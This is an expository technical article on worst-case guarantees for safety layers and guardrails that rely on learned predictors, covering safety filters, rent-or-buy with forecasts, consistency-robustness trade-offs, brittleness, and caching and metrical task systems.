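# Worst-case guarantees for safety layers that follow a learned predictor

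## What a safety layer is and how its cost is measured

A safety layer checks each action that an agent proposes and either lets it through or replaces it before it takes effect. The agent may be a driver, a robot, or an AI system that runs commands on a computer. Robotics papers call this component a safety filter, while papers on AI systems often call it a guardrail. Many safety layers rely on a predictor, a learned model that estimates what will happen if the action goes ahead. These estimates are sometimes badly wrong. The field of algorithms with predictions, or learning-augmented algorithms, is a branch of computer science that studies decision rules that use forecasts of unknown quality. Its theorems give upper bounds on the cost of such rules.

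### The parts of a safety layer

Automatic emergency braking is a familiar example. The proposed action is the driver's foot on the accelerator. The predictor is software that reads the car's sensors and estimates whether the car is about to hit something. The rule for intervening triggers the fallback, hard braking, when that estimate crosses a threshold. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety announced in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 manufacturers had fulfilled a pledge to fit the system to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds sold in the US. Stricter federal requirements are due in 2029, but *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that regulators have proposed moving the deadline to 2031. The required tests include intervening at up to 90 mph to avoid a moving vehicle ahead and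 at up to 45 mph to avoid a pedestrian.

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, found the same anatomy in a wide range of robotic designs. They divide a filter into a monitor, an intervention scheme and a fallback policy. In the least restrictive design the monitor uses a value function V. For any state, V gives the smallest margin from failure that the system will ever reach if the best possible safety policy takes over now. A negative V means that failure has become unavoidable in the worst case. The rule is then:

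executed action = the proposed action, if V(next state) ≥ 0 under every disturbance allowed for; otherwise the fallback action

An action therefore passes if the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards. If the fallback can keep the system safe at the start, it can do so at every later time, because every action that passes preserves this ability. A recent tutorial, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), gives the same definition and condition. The guarantee requires a correct V, which engineers can compute numerically only for systems with up to about six continuous variables. For larger systems they often train a neural network to approximate V, and Hsu and colleagues caution that filters built on such networks come with no guarantees.

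The fallback needs as much scrutiny as the predictor. Pandya, Bland and colleagues observed in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) that most guardrails for language-model agents only detect and refuse risky actions. Refusal is not always safe. If an agent is driving a car towards an obstacle at high speed and the guardrail blocks its steering, the car crashes. A theorem that assumes the fallback has its own guarantee does not cover a guardrail that only refuses.

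### Where the term comes from

The name "safety layer" comes from work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, wanted an agent to learn to control equipment such as a datacentre's cooling system without ever exceeding a limit on temperature or pressure, even during training. Their predictor is a linear model of each limited quantity. If c is the current temperature, s the state and a the action, then

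c(next step) ≈ c(now) + g(s) · a

where g is a small neural network that estimates how strongly each part of the action moves the temperature. The layer looks for the action closest to the proposed action u that keeps the predicted temperature at or below the limit C. When at most one limit binds at a time, the answer takes a few lines of arithmetic:

a = u − m · g(s), with m = max{0, (c(now) + g(s) · u − C) / (g(s) · g(s))}

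The numerator is the predicted overshoot. If the model predicts none, m is zero and the action passes unchanged. Otherwise the layer shifts the action just far enough to remove the overshoot. This is gentler than emergency braking, which discards the driver's action. Dalal and colleagues also describe a cruder backstop used in industry, a conservative controller that takes over when the system nears its operating limits.

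The predictor was trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each of four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without leaving a bounded region. Across ten runs of each task, the layer allowed no violations. With the usual alternative, penalising the agent for going near the boundary, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation. The layer's result is experimental, not proved, and it depends on the effects of an action being short-lived, so that a correction one step ahead comes in time. In the same experiments, training data in which the agent held a single random action for a whole episode gave a more accurate predictor but a worse safety layer, so accuracy on logged data was a poor guide to how well the layer would work once it was choosing the actions.

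### Three costs

A safety layer can cause its owner three kinds of loss. It can miss a danger and allow harm. It can raise a false alarm and lose the value of a good action. Each switch between the agent and the fallback also causes a loss, whether or not the switch was right.

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) measures the first two with simulated race cars. It compares a cautious and a permissive setting of one filter over 60 laps each. When the tyres gripped as the filter's model assumed, neither setting led to a crash, and the cautious one was about a second a lap slower (31.4 seconds against 30.4). The researchers then lowered the friction without updating the filter's model, and the car crashed in 10 of 60 laps with the permissive setting and in none with the cautious one. In these tests, the extra caution prevented crashes only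 when the model was wrong, which a filter generally cannot detect.

Switching costs appear when an agent keeps pushing against the limit. Hsu and colleagues describe the chatter and erratic motion that result when a filter repeatedly overrides and releases a robot. With an AI system, an intervention often takes up a person's attention. A common safeguard for coding agents pauses each risky-looking command until a human approves it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that a guard which escalates more commands can be less safe than one which escalates fewer. The finding comes from a model of fatigue applied to scored data, with no human reviewers. But false alarms cause missed dangers in that model, which is a reason to doubt that the three costs are independent.

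### The running example

The simplest problem of this kind involves one decision. An operator doubts an AI agent. Each day that the danger lasts, the operator can either pay 1 for close review of everything the agent does or pay B once for a verified replacement that needs no review. Nobody knows T, the number of days the danger will last.

Computer scientists call this the rent-or-buy problem, or ski rental, after a skier who must choose between renting skis by the day and buying them without knowing how long the season will be. The costs, as *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) sets them out, are simple. An operator who buys the replacement on day t pays (t − 1) + B, and one who never buys pays T. Someone who knew T in advance would pay

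OPT = min{T, B}

which is the offline optimum, the lowest cost achievable with full knowledge of events. If B is 100, a danger of 30 days has an optimum of 30, and a danger of 300 days has an optimum of 100. Now add a predictor that forecasts the length of the danger. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, define the prediction error η as the absolute difference between the forecast and T, and assume nothing about how large it is or where it comes from.

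### Competitive ratio, consistency, robustness and smoothness

The definitions below follow the survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* by Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026). "Cost" means expected cost whenever the rule or the input is random.

| Term | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive ratio | the largest value of cost / OPT over all inputs | The rule never pays more than this multiple of what hindsight would have paid. |
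| Consistency, c | cost ≤ c · OPT whenever η = 0 | The guarantee when the prediction is exactly right. |
| Robustness, r | cost ≤ r · OPT for every input and every prediction | The cap that holds however wrong the prediction is. |
| Smoothness, f | cost ≤ f(η) · OPT, where f never decreases | The guarantee weakens gradually as the error grows. |

The original papers use these words in other senses. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii (2018) set up the first general framework in *Competitive caching with machine learned advice*. Their "robust" corresponds to smoothness in the table, and their "competitive" corresponds to robustness. They also measured error relative to OPT, because repeating a sequence of events doubles the total error even though the predictor is no worse, and dividing by OPT removes this effect. *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions* (2020) noted that definitions still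 varied enough between papers to make direct comparison difficult.

A rule can satisfy a smoothness bound and still have no limit on its worst-case ratio. Suppose the operator follows the forecast, buying the replacement on the first day if the forecast is at least B and otherwise paying for review for as long as the danger lasts. Kumar and colleagues prove that this rule never costs more than OPT + η. Dividing by OPT gives a smoothness bound, f = 1 + η/OPT, and a consistency of 1. But if B = 100, the forecast is 99 days and the danger lasts 10,000 days, the operator pays 10,000 when the best choice in hindsight would have cost 100, a ratio of 100. At 100,000 days the ratio is 1,000. The smoothness bound still holds because the error grows along with the loss, but for the same reason it doesn't cap the ratio. A rule is robust only if some limit holds whatever the error, and this requires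 hedging against the forecast. In rent-or-buy rules, the operator sets the amount of hedging in advance through a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, with smaller values meaning more trust in the forecast.

### Two kinds of adversary

"Every input" in these definitions conceals a choice. Theorists picture the input as the work of an adversary who wants the ratio to be as large as possible, and the bound depends on what the adversary can see. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues drew the distinctions in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (1994). An oblivious adversary knows the rule but must write down the whole sequence of events σ before the rule draws any random numbers. A ratio of c against this adversary means

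E[cost(σ)] ≤ c · OPT(σ) + constant, for every fixed σ

or, in words, that the rule does well on average over its own random draws, on any sequence that ignores them. An adaptive adversary chooses each event after seeing the rule's earlier actions, so that event i + 1 is a function q(a₁, …, aᵢ) of the first i actions. The sequence itself is now random, and the requirement becomes

E[cost(σ)] ≤ c · E[OPT(σ)] + constant, for every such q

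which means that the rule does well even when events respond to what it does. (This is the stronger, offline version. In a weaker one the adversary must also answer each event on the spot, and its own cost replaces OPT.)

If the operator picks the replacement day at random, an oblivious adversary knows the probability of each day but not which day was picked. An adaptive adversary can wait until the operator has paid for the replacement and end the danger that same day. When the rule uses no randomness, the two adversaries are equally powerful, because anyone who knows the rule can work out its actions in advance.

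Lykouris and Vassilvitskii assume that the sequence of requests is fixed in advance. This assumption suits a computer's memory cache better than an agent that changes its behaviour when a safety layer overrides it. With such an agent, the size or direction of the prediction error may depend on what the agent or the layer does. Zhao and colleagues call this kind of error endogenous and count it among the field's open problems.

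### What a ratio leaves out, and three kinds of bound

A competitive ratio divides a safety layer's total cost by the optimal cost in hindsight, so all costs must be in one unit and the optimum must be above zero. A safety layer may not meet either requirement. Over a period with no danger, the optimum is to allow every action at no cost, so a single false alarm makes the ratio infinite. Theorems avoid this problem with an additive constant, as in the formulas above. Finding a common unit is harder. The running example measures every cost in money because it assumes that close review catches whatever the agent does wrong. If a harmful action gets past the reviewer and cannot be undone, it is not obvious that any number of review days equals the harm.

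Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, trace the difficulty to adding up losses over time. A theory that requires only a low average loss permits any number of serious mistakes, provided they become rare. For irreparable harm, they instead multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. If μₜ is that chance at step t, given that no catastrophe has happened before, the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T. With a 0.1% risk at each step, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is about 37%. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), adds that nobody observes these probabilities, only whether the catastrophe occurred, so a layer cannot simply learn them from feedback.

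Theorems about safety layers therefore bound different quantities. Competitive analysis bounds total cost, cost ≤ r · OPT. Other methods bound an error rate: over a long run, the layer errs on at most a fraction α of its decisions. An error rate of 1% over 10,000 actions allows 100 errors, whether on trivial actions or on the worst ones. A third kind of theorem bounds the probability of harm, P(harm) ≤ δ, and the strength of this bound depends on the period it covers. Hsu and colleagues note that some guarantees cover all future time, while others cover a limited horizon or each step separately. A per-step guarantee of 0.1% is compatible with the 37% survival rate above. They also distinguish these probabilistic guarantees from robust ones, which rule out failure for every disturbance within a stated range but do not cover disturbances outside it.

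Converting one kind of bound into another requires extra information. If a theorem limits expected total cost to 300, and the operator assigns a cost of 30,000 to a harmful event, then the probability of that event is at most 300/30,000, or 1%, since a higher probability would by itself push the expected cost above 300. If nobody is willing to assign the event a cost, the limit on total cost does not limit its probability.

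## Theorems for a single decision, with no assumption about the predictor

The operator in the running example has only to decide on which day, if any, to pay B for the verified replacement. Computer scientists have solved this problem almost completely. They know the best ratio an operator can guarantee without a forecast, and how much of that guarantee the operator must give up to benefit from a forecast that turns out to be right. These guarantees hold wherever the forecast comes from and however wrong it is.

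### Without a forecast

An operator with no forecast can pay for review for B − 1 days and buy on day B. If the danger ends before day B, the operator has paid the optimum. Otherwise the operator pays (B − 1) + B, while the optimum is B. The ratio of the operator's cost to the optimum therefore never exceeds 2 − 1/B, which is 1.99 when B = 100.

No other fixed day gives a better guarantee. Suppose the operator plans to buy on day M and the danger ends that day. The cost is then M − 1 + B. If M is less than B, the optimal cost is M, and the ratio 1 + (B − 1)/M is above 1.99. If M is more than B, the optimal cost is B, and the ratio is at least 2.

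Picking the day at random does better against an oblivious adversary. The best such rule buys on day i, for i from 1 to B, with probability proportional to (1 − 1/B)^(B − i). With B = 100, day 100 is about 2.7 times as likely as day 1. These weights make the expected cost the same multiple of the optimum no matter when the danger ends, so an adversary gains nothing by choosing one length over another. This multiple, the lowest that any randomised rule can guarantee, is 1.577 for B = 100 and approaches e/(e − 1), about 1.58, as B grows.

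### A rule that uses the forecast

Now let y be the forecast length of the danger. The rule that Kumar and colleagues first published in 2018 keeps the operator from trusting y completely:

buy on day ⌈λB⌉ if y ≥ B; buy on day ⌈B/λ⌉ if y < B

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A smaller λ, meaning more trust, moves the purchase earlier after a long forecast and later after a short one. At λ = 1 the forecast makes no difference and the operator buys on day B. With B = 100 and λ = 1/2, the two possible days are 50 and 200, and the costs are as follows.

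| Forecast | Actual danger | Operator's cost | Optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | 100 days or more | 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 100 days or more | ends on day 50 | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| under 100 days | under 100 days | its length, T | T | 1 |
| under 100 days | 200 days or more | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

After a forecast of 99 days, a danger of 10,000 days now costs the operator 299 instead of 10,000. But whenever a long forecast is right, the operator pays for 49 days of review that a fully trusting operator would have avoided by buying on day 1 for 100.

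The same cases give the general bounds. If a long forecast is exactly right, the operator pays ⌈λB⌉ − 1 + B, which is at most (1 + λ)B, while the optimum is B. If a short forecast is correct, the operator pays the optimum. Consistency is therefore 1 + λ.

The robustness ratio, the operator's cost divided by the optimum, is at most 1 + 1/λ whether the forecast is long or short. After a long forecast, the ratio is largest when the danger ends on the day of purchase, because the operator's cost stays the same afterwards while the optimum can only grow. That ratio is 1 + (B − 1)/⌈λB⌉, which is at most 1 + 1/λ. After a short forecast, the ratio is largest when the danger lasts at least until day ⌈B/λ⌉. The operator then pays at most B + B/λ and the optimum is B, so the ratio is again at most 1 + 1/λ.

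Between these extremes the bound depends on the prediction error η = |y − T|. There are three cases in which the operator pays more than the optimum because of an error:

- The forecast is long but the danger lasts fewer than B days. The operator pays at most (1 + λ)B. Since B ≤ y ≤ T + η, this is at most (1 + λ)(OPT + η).
- The forecast is short, and the danger lasts more than B days but ends before the purchase. The operator pays T, which is less than B + η, or OPT + η.
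- The forecast is short and the danger lasts until the purchase. The error is then at least B/λ − B, so B/λ is at most η/(1 − λ), and the operator pays at most OPT + η/(1 − λ).

Putting the cases together gives

cost / OPT ≤ min{1 + 1/λ, 1 + λ + η / ((1 − λ) · OPT)}

Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, tightened the last case by replacing the factor 1/(1 − λ) with 1 + λ. The error-dependent part then simplifies to cost ≤ (1 + λ)(OPT + η). Suppose λ = 1/2, the forecast is 120 days and the danger lasts 80. The operator buys on day 50 and pays 149. The original bound allows 200, and the tighter one allows 180. At this λ, the tighter bound reaches the cap of 3 · OPT when the error equals OPT, and for larger errors only the cap is informative.

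### Why near-perfect consistency is expensive

No deterministic rule offers a better trade-off when B is large. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) gives a short proof, which also appears in two earlier papers. The proof compares two futures that look identical until the money is spent.

Take a forecast y well above B, and suppose the operator wants consistency 1 + λ for some λ below 1. A deterministic rule must settle on one day t. In the first future the forecast is right. If t were later than B, the operator would pay at least 2B, or would still be paying for review when the danger ended, and in either case the cost would be above (1 + λ)B. So t is at most B, the cost is t − 1 + B, and consistency requires

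t ≤ λB + 1

In the second future the danger ends on day t. The operator sees nothing different before buying and pays the same amount, but the optimum is now only t. The ratio is

1 + (B − 1)/t ≥ 1 + (B − 1)/(λB + 1)

which approaches 1 + 1/λ as B grows. With B = 100, an operator who insists on paying at most 10% too much after a correct forecast must buy by day 11, and then risks a ratio of 10. One who insists on paying nothing extra must buy on day 1 and risks a ratio of 100.

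Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, put the result in a compact form, treating time as continuous. For any r of 2 or more, a purchase keeps the ratio below r in every future exactly when it falls between B/(r − 1) and B(r − 1). For r = 3 and B = 100, that is the window from day 50 to day 200. The operator can therefore fix the window without looking at the forecast and let the forecast choose a day inside it. However bad the predictor is, it cannot push the purchase outside the window. Written in terms of consistency c and robustness r, the best trade-off is

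(c − 1)(r − 1) = 1

A safety layer often receives a recommended action instead of a number, and the same trade-off applies to at least one problem of that kind. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) studies a network that appears piece by piece, in which the algorithm must select points so that every link touches a selected one. The hardest case is a hub linked to many outer points, where the advice is to select the hub. Selecting the outer points one at a time corresponds to renting, and selecting the hub to buying. A deterministic algorithm with robustness 1 + 1/λ again cannot have consistency below 1 + λ.

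### Random purchase days

Randomisation improves the trade-off too. Kumar and colleagues let the operator draw the day from 1 to k with probability proportional to (1 − 1/B)^(k − i), where k is about λB after a long forecast and B/λ after a short one. With B = 100 and λ = 1/2, a correct long forecast now leads to an expected cost of 126.6 instead of 149, and the worst expected ratio falls from 2.99 to 2.53. For large B the consistency is λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) and the robustness 1/(1 − e^(−λ)). (The 2018 version claimed slightly too much for finite B, and the authors have since corrected it.)

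Wei and Zhang proved that these figures are the best possible for large B. They treat the probability of buying on each day as an unknown. Consistency then becomes one linear inequality in these unknowns, and robustness becomes one more for each possible length of the danger. A rule with a given pair of guarantees exists only if some set of probabilities satisfies all the inequalities at once. Solving the system shows that a randomised rule with robustness r must have

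c ≥ r · ln(1 + 1/(r − 1))

The table compares the two trade-offs for large B.

| Robustness r | Best consistency, deterministic | Best consistency, randomised |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | impossible | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 101 | 1.01 | 1.005 |

For the larger values of r, randomisation roughly halves the extra cost after a correct forecast. This gain disappears against an adaptive adversary who, after a long forecast, ends the danger on the day of purchase. With B = 100 and λ = 1/2, the expected cost is still 126.6, but the optimal cost averages 27.6, so the ratio is 4.6. The deterministic rule's ratio stays at 2.98 in the same circumstances. The deterministic rule is therefore the better choice for an operator who suspects the danger responds to the purchase.

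### Tossing a coin at the start

A simpler use of randomness is to toss a coin once, at the outset, and either follow the forecast completely or ignore it and buy on day B. With a fair coin, a correct forecast leads to an expected ratio of at most 1.5, the same as the rule above with λ = 1/2. The worst case is quite different. If the forecast is short and the danger lasts T days, with T at least B, an operator who follows the forecast with probability q has an expected cost of

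q · T + (1 − q) · (2B − 1)

For any q above zero, this grows without limit as T increases, though more slowly when q is small. With B = 100 and a 1% chance of following the forecast, a danger lasting a million days leads to an average loss of about 10,200, which is 102 times the optimum. Zhao and colleagues show that whenever following the predictor can lead to a loss that is an unlimited multiple of the optimum, every such mixture has an unlimited ratio too.

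The rule of Kumar and colleagues avoids this because it follows the forecast only up to a deadline. A coin toss would also be safe if each branch had its own limit on the ratio, since the expected ratio could not then exceed the average of those limits. Switching between branches during a long run of decisions raises further difficulties, which belong to the theory of repeated decisions.

### Problems with a steeper trade-off

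In rent-or-buy, a cap of 3 allows a consistency of 1.5 however large B is. Other single-choice problems, such as one-max search, have much less favourable trade-offs. In one-max search, an owner sees prices one at a time and must sell an asset at one of them, without returning to an earlier price. All prices lie between L and U, and θ = U/L. The ratio is now the highest price divided by the price obtained. Without a forecast, the best deterministic guarantee is √θ. *Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Conversion Problems* (2021) proves that, with a forecast of the highest price, c · r ≥ θ. If prices range from 1 to 100, the owner can guarantee a ratio of 10 without a forecast, but a consistency of 4 requires accepting a worst case of 25.

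Selling in parts eases the trade-off considerably. This variant, one-way trading, lets the owner sell a little at each price level as a hedge. The same paper proves that a deterministic rule with robustness r must have

c ≥ θ / [θ/r + (θ − 1)(1 − (1/r) · ln((θ − 1)/(r − 1)))]

and that a rule exists which attains this. For θ = 100 a cap of 10 allows a consistency of about 1.17. When the owner had to sell everything at once, the same cap allowed only 10.

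The trade-off is steep again in a recent problem from electricity purchasing. Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading*, consider a buyer who must acquire one unit of energy within N rounds. The buyer pays the price of each purchase, plus a charge of C times the largest purchase made in any round. Utilities bill large customers in a similar way. Since every plan costs at least L + C/N, the natural measure of difficulty is

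κ = U / (L + C/N)

Without advice, the best achievable ratio is of order √κ. The predictor recommends a purchase for every round. Any algorithm whose cost is at most c times that of the recommended plan must have

r ≥ κ / (12c)

The proof has the same structure as the one for rent-or-buy. Prices stay at an intermediate level p for the first half of the rounds, and the advice is to buy everything then, in equal parts. If prices jump to U for the second half, the advice was optimal and costs U/(2c), so a c-consistent algorithm may spend at most U/2. Every unit not bought early costs U, so the algorithm must buy at least half of the energy early. If prices instead drop to L, the algorithm has already made the same early purchases and spent at least U/(4c), whereas a buyer who waited would have paid at most 3(L + C/N). Dividing the first amount by the second gives the bound.

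If κ is 10,000, an algorithm without advice can guarantee a ratio of 200. An algorithm that promises to pay at most twice the cost of the recommended plan cannot guarantee a ratio below 417, and this bound grows in proportion to κ. In rent-or-buy, requiring a consistency of 2 does not weaken the worst-case guarantee, because buying on day B already achieves it. The difference comes mostly from having to buy before a deadline at unknown prices rather than from the peak charge, since the argument still works as C shrinks towards zero.

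Taking a weighted average of the advice's purchase and a cautious plan's purchase in each round fails for much the same reason as the coin toss. The average incurs a fixed share of the advice's peak charge, however bad the advice is. Bibbens and colleagues instead cap the purchases and the spending that the advice can trigger, and their algorithm matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. The constant matters in practice. In the main setting of their simulations, the limit proved for the algorithm at consistency close to 1 is the same as the limit for any plan that buys exactly one unit. That setting has L = 0, C = U/2 and N = 96, so κ = 192, and both limits are 288 times the optimal cost when prices stay in the assumed range.

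### Brittleness

Consistency describes a forecast that is exactly right, which real forecasts of continuous quantities almost never are. Benomar and Perchet call a rule brittle if an arbitrarily small error can already produce its worst ratio. In symbols, a rule with robustness r is brittle if, for every ε > 0,

the largest value of cost / OPT over all cases with |x − y| ≤ εx is r

where x is the true value and y the forecast. For such a rule the consistency figure is of little practical use.

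One of their examples is a search along a straight road for an object at an unknown distance in an unknown direction. The best deterministic method without a forecast walks out and back in alternating directions, doubling the distance each time, and never covers more than 9 times the distance to the object. An earlier method chooses the turning points so that one falls exactly on the object's forecast position. It keeps the bound of 9 and achieves a consistency of 3, and no deterministic method improves on this pair. But if the object lies one step beyond the forecast, the searcher turns round just before reaching it and walks the whole length of the other side before coming back, so the total distance walked rises from 3 to almost 9 times the distance to the object.

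Benomar and Perchet remedy this by having the searcher walk a random distance past the forecast. They multiply the forecast by a random factor whose average is 1 + ρ. For ρ = 1/2, the consistency worsens from 3 to 4 and the cap stays at 9. But if the object is 1% beyond the forecast, the expected ratio is now at most 4.24, compared with about 8.9 without the random factor.

One-max search has a similar flaw. With prices from 1 to 100 and a cap of 25, the best-known rule responds to a forecast of 25 by waiting for a price of at least 25. If the highest price is 24.99, the owner rejects it and may have to accept 1 at the end. Lowering the threshold at random removes this sudden drop in performance but worsens both consistency and robustness. *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (2025) develops rules that degrade gradually while staying on the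 best trade-off curve between consistency and robustness.

Spyros Angelopoulos, Christoph Dürr, Alex Elenter and Yanni Lefki proved in 2024, as Benomar and Perchet report, that every rule on the best trade-off curve for one-way trading is brittle. An optimal rule can therefore lose the favourable figure of 1.17 above entirely at the slightest error. An owner who wants protection against small errors must accept a worse combination of consistency and robustness.

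Rent-or-buy is one of the easier cases. When the cost of buying, B, is large, the rule of Kumar and colleagues achieves the best trade-off possible for a deterministic rule between its guarantee when the prediction is correct and its guarantee when the prediction is arbitrarily wrong. Its error-dependent bound approaches 1 + λ as the prediction error goes to zero.

### Choosing the trade-off for each forecast

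Consistency and robustness each describe the worst forecast the operator might receive, so the operator may be able to do better once a particular forecast arrives. In *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Li, Christianson and Li (2025) define both measures separately for each forecast and look for rules that no other rule beats on any forecast. Given a cap on the ratio, their general method first finds the best consistency available for the forecast received. It then selects the rule with the lowest worst-case ratio among those that achieve this consistency.

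The improvement in rent-or-buy is large when the forecast is short. With B = 100 and λ = 1/2, the older rule waits until day 200 to buy. Buying on day 100 costs the same if the forecast is right, because the danger ends before either date. If the forecast is wrong, the operator pays at most 199 instead of 299. The worst ratio after a short forecast falls from 1 + 1/λ to 2 − 1/B, with no loss of consistency.

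When the forecast is between 100 and 149 days, Li and colleagues have the operator buy on the day after the forecast end of the danger. If a forecast of 120 days is correct, the operator pays 120 instead of the 149 it would pay under the older rule. The worst ratio for that forecast falls from 2.98 to 2.2. Above 149 days the new rule buys on day 50, as the old one does, so the overall cap remains about 3.

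The new rule achieves these gains by giving up smoothness, so a small forecast error can sharply raise its cost. Suppose the forecast is 120 days and the danger lasts 121. Under the new rule the operator waits 120 days and then buys, for a total cost of 220. Under the older rule the cost would be 149. If the forecast is 99 days and the danger lasts 100, the new rule costs 199 and the older one 100. In both examples, an error of one day gives the new rule its worst possible ratio for that forecast. Li and colleagues tested the rule on simulated dangers of up to 1,000 days, where it beat the older rule at every level of accuracy. But their forecasts were either exactly right or had a random error with a standard deviation of 500 days, so near misses were rare.

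Benomar and Perchet had studied this choice for short forecasts. They let the purchase fall anywhere between day B and day B/λ, using a second parameter ρ between 0 and 1:

purchase time after a short forecast = (1 + ρ(1/λ − 1)) · B

Consistency and robustness are the same for every ρ, but the factor multiplying the error is 1 + λ/ρ, which grows without limit as the purchase moves towards day B. Buying early has an advantage, however, if the forecast has a known probability of falling on the right side of B. With λ = 1/2 and a probability of 90%, the bound on the average ratio is 1.65 for buying on day 200 and 1.55 for buying on day 100 (again with B = 100). So an operator who expects near misses should wait longer, and one who expects forecasts to be either good or useless should buy on day B, but the theorems can't be used to determine which kind of predictor the operator has.

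For one-max search, Li and colleagues also offer a version that tolerates small errors. The owner chooses a margin ε in advance and, for forecasts in the middle of the range, sets the selling threshold ε below the forecast. The consistency guarantee then covers every error up to ε without worsening the trade-off, which is still c · r = θ provided that ε is small compared with the range of prices.

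Li and colleagues expect that extending their method to many rounds of decisions would require further assumptions, such as that the algorithm's actions have a negligible effect on later predictions.

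## Theorems for repeated decisions, with a predictor and a fallback

The rent-or-buy problem ends once the operator buys the verified replacement, but most safety layers have to keep making decisions, each starting from the state the previous one left. A single bad prediction can therefore raise costs for many steps, and switching costs add up. Theorists have studied these effects mainly in caching and metrical task systems.

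### Caching and metrical task systems

In caching, a computer has a fast memory with k slots, and requests for items arrive one at a time. A miss occurs when the requested item is not in the fast memory. The computer must then fetch the item and, if the memory is full, choose another item to drop. Its loss is the number of misses. The best item to drop, in hindsight, is the one whose next request is furthest in the future.

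Zhao and colleagues report that, without predictions, no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below k, and that the common rule of dropping the least recently used item achieves k. The best randomised ratio against an oblivious adversary is H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which grows like the logarithm of k. For 100 slots, the best deterministic ratio is 100 and the best randomised ratio is 5.19.

A metrical task system is more general. It consists of a set of states with a distance between every two of them. At each step t the decision-maker sees what every state would cost at that step, and then stays put or moves:

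cost of step t = dist(previous state, new state) + ℓₜ(new state)

where ℓₜ gives the cost of each state at step t. The decision-maker knows nothing about later steps. Caching is a special case in which each state is a possible content of the memory. A safety layer is roughly a system with two states, "agent in control" and "fallback in control", if the price of a handover is the only lasting effect of a choice. Coester, Tudose and Turoczy (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Online Minimization with Dual Predictions*, give the limits without predictions. For n states the best deterministic ratio is exactly 2n − 1, so 3 for two states, and the best randomised ratio lies between the order of log n and log² n, depending on the distances.

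### What goes wrong when a rule trusts the predictor

Lykouris and Vassilvitskii gave a caching rule predictions of when each item will next be requested. The obvious rule treats the predictions as correct and drops the item with the latest predicted request. This is optimal when the predictions are right, but it can fail badly when they are wrong, as a small example shows.

Suppose there are two slots and three items, a, b and c. One request for a arrives, then 100 requests alternating between b and c, and the pattern repeats. The best policy drops a immediately and has two misses per repetition. If the predictor forecasts, whenever a appears, that it will return in two steps, the rule never drops a. Items b and c then keep displacing each other from the other slot, and all 100 requests are misses, for a ratio of 50. With 1,000 alternating requests, the ratio is 500. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii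 show that changing the rule to drop any item whose predicted time has already passed fails in a similar way with three slots and four items.

Their own rule, Predictive Marker, builds on an older randomised method called Marker. Marker marks each item when a request for it arrives and, on a miss, drops a random unmarked item. If a miss occurs when every item in memory is marked, it erases the marks and begins a new phase. Predictive Marker lets the predictor choose which unmarked item to drop, up to a limit. If a dropped item comes back and forces another drop, the rule links the two drops into a chain. Once a chain is longer than H_k, the rule makes any further drops in it at random. The consistency is 2 and the robustness is 4H_k, or about 20.7 for 100 slots. Between these values, the bound grows with the square root of η/OPT. Because each phase starts afresh, a burst of bad predictions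 raises the bound only for the phases in which it occurs.

Here η is the sum of the errors in the predicted request times, and it can be a poor measure of the harm they do. *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions* gives two examples. Adding one step to every predicted time produces an error that grows with the length of the sequence but doesn't change the order of the items or the decisions. Swapping two predicted times can produce an error of only 2 but change which item is dropped, with long-lasting effects. Coester and colleagues describe a case in which one wrong prediction eliminates a leading caching algorithm's whole advantage over algorithms that use no predictor.

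### Switching when costs pass a threshold

For metrical task systems, *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions* assumes that the predictor recommends a state pₜ at each step. The error η is the total distance between the recommended states and those of an optimal solution. A recommended state can be close to the optimal one and still be very expensive at that step, so the prediction-follower allows itself a detour. It moves to the state x that minimises

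ℓₜ(x) + 2 · dist(x, pₜ)

and its total cost is at most OPT + 4η. The proof starts from the optimal solution and replaces its states with the follower's, one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most a trip there and back plus the difference in the two states' costs, and the choice of x keeps this sum below four times that step's error.

This bound has no cap, so the method needs a fallback with a guaranteed ratio α. In 1994, Fiat, Rabani and Ravid published a way to combine such algorithms for a related problem. The layer simulates the follower and the fallback from the same starting state and keeps a running total of each one's simulated cost. In round ℓ = 0, 1, 2, … it follows one of them until that one's total reaches 2^ℓ, then switches to the other. The limits are therefore 1, 4, 16, … for the follower and 2, 8, 32, … for the fallback. The layer needs no estimate of the prediction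 error, because these totals alone determine when it switches.

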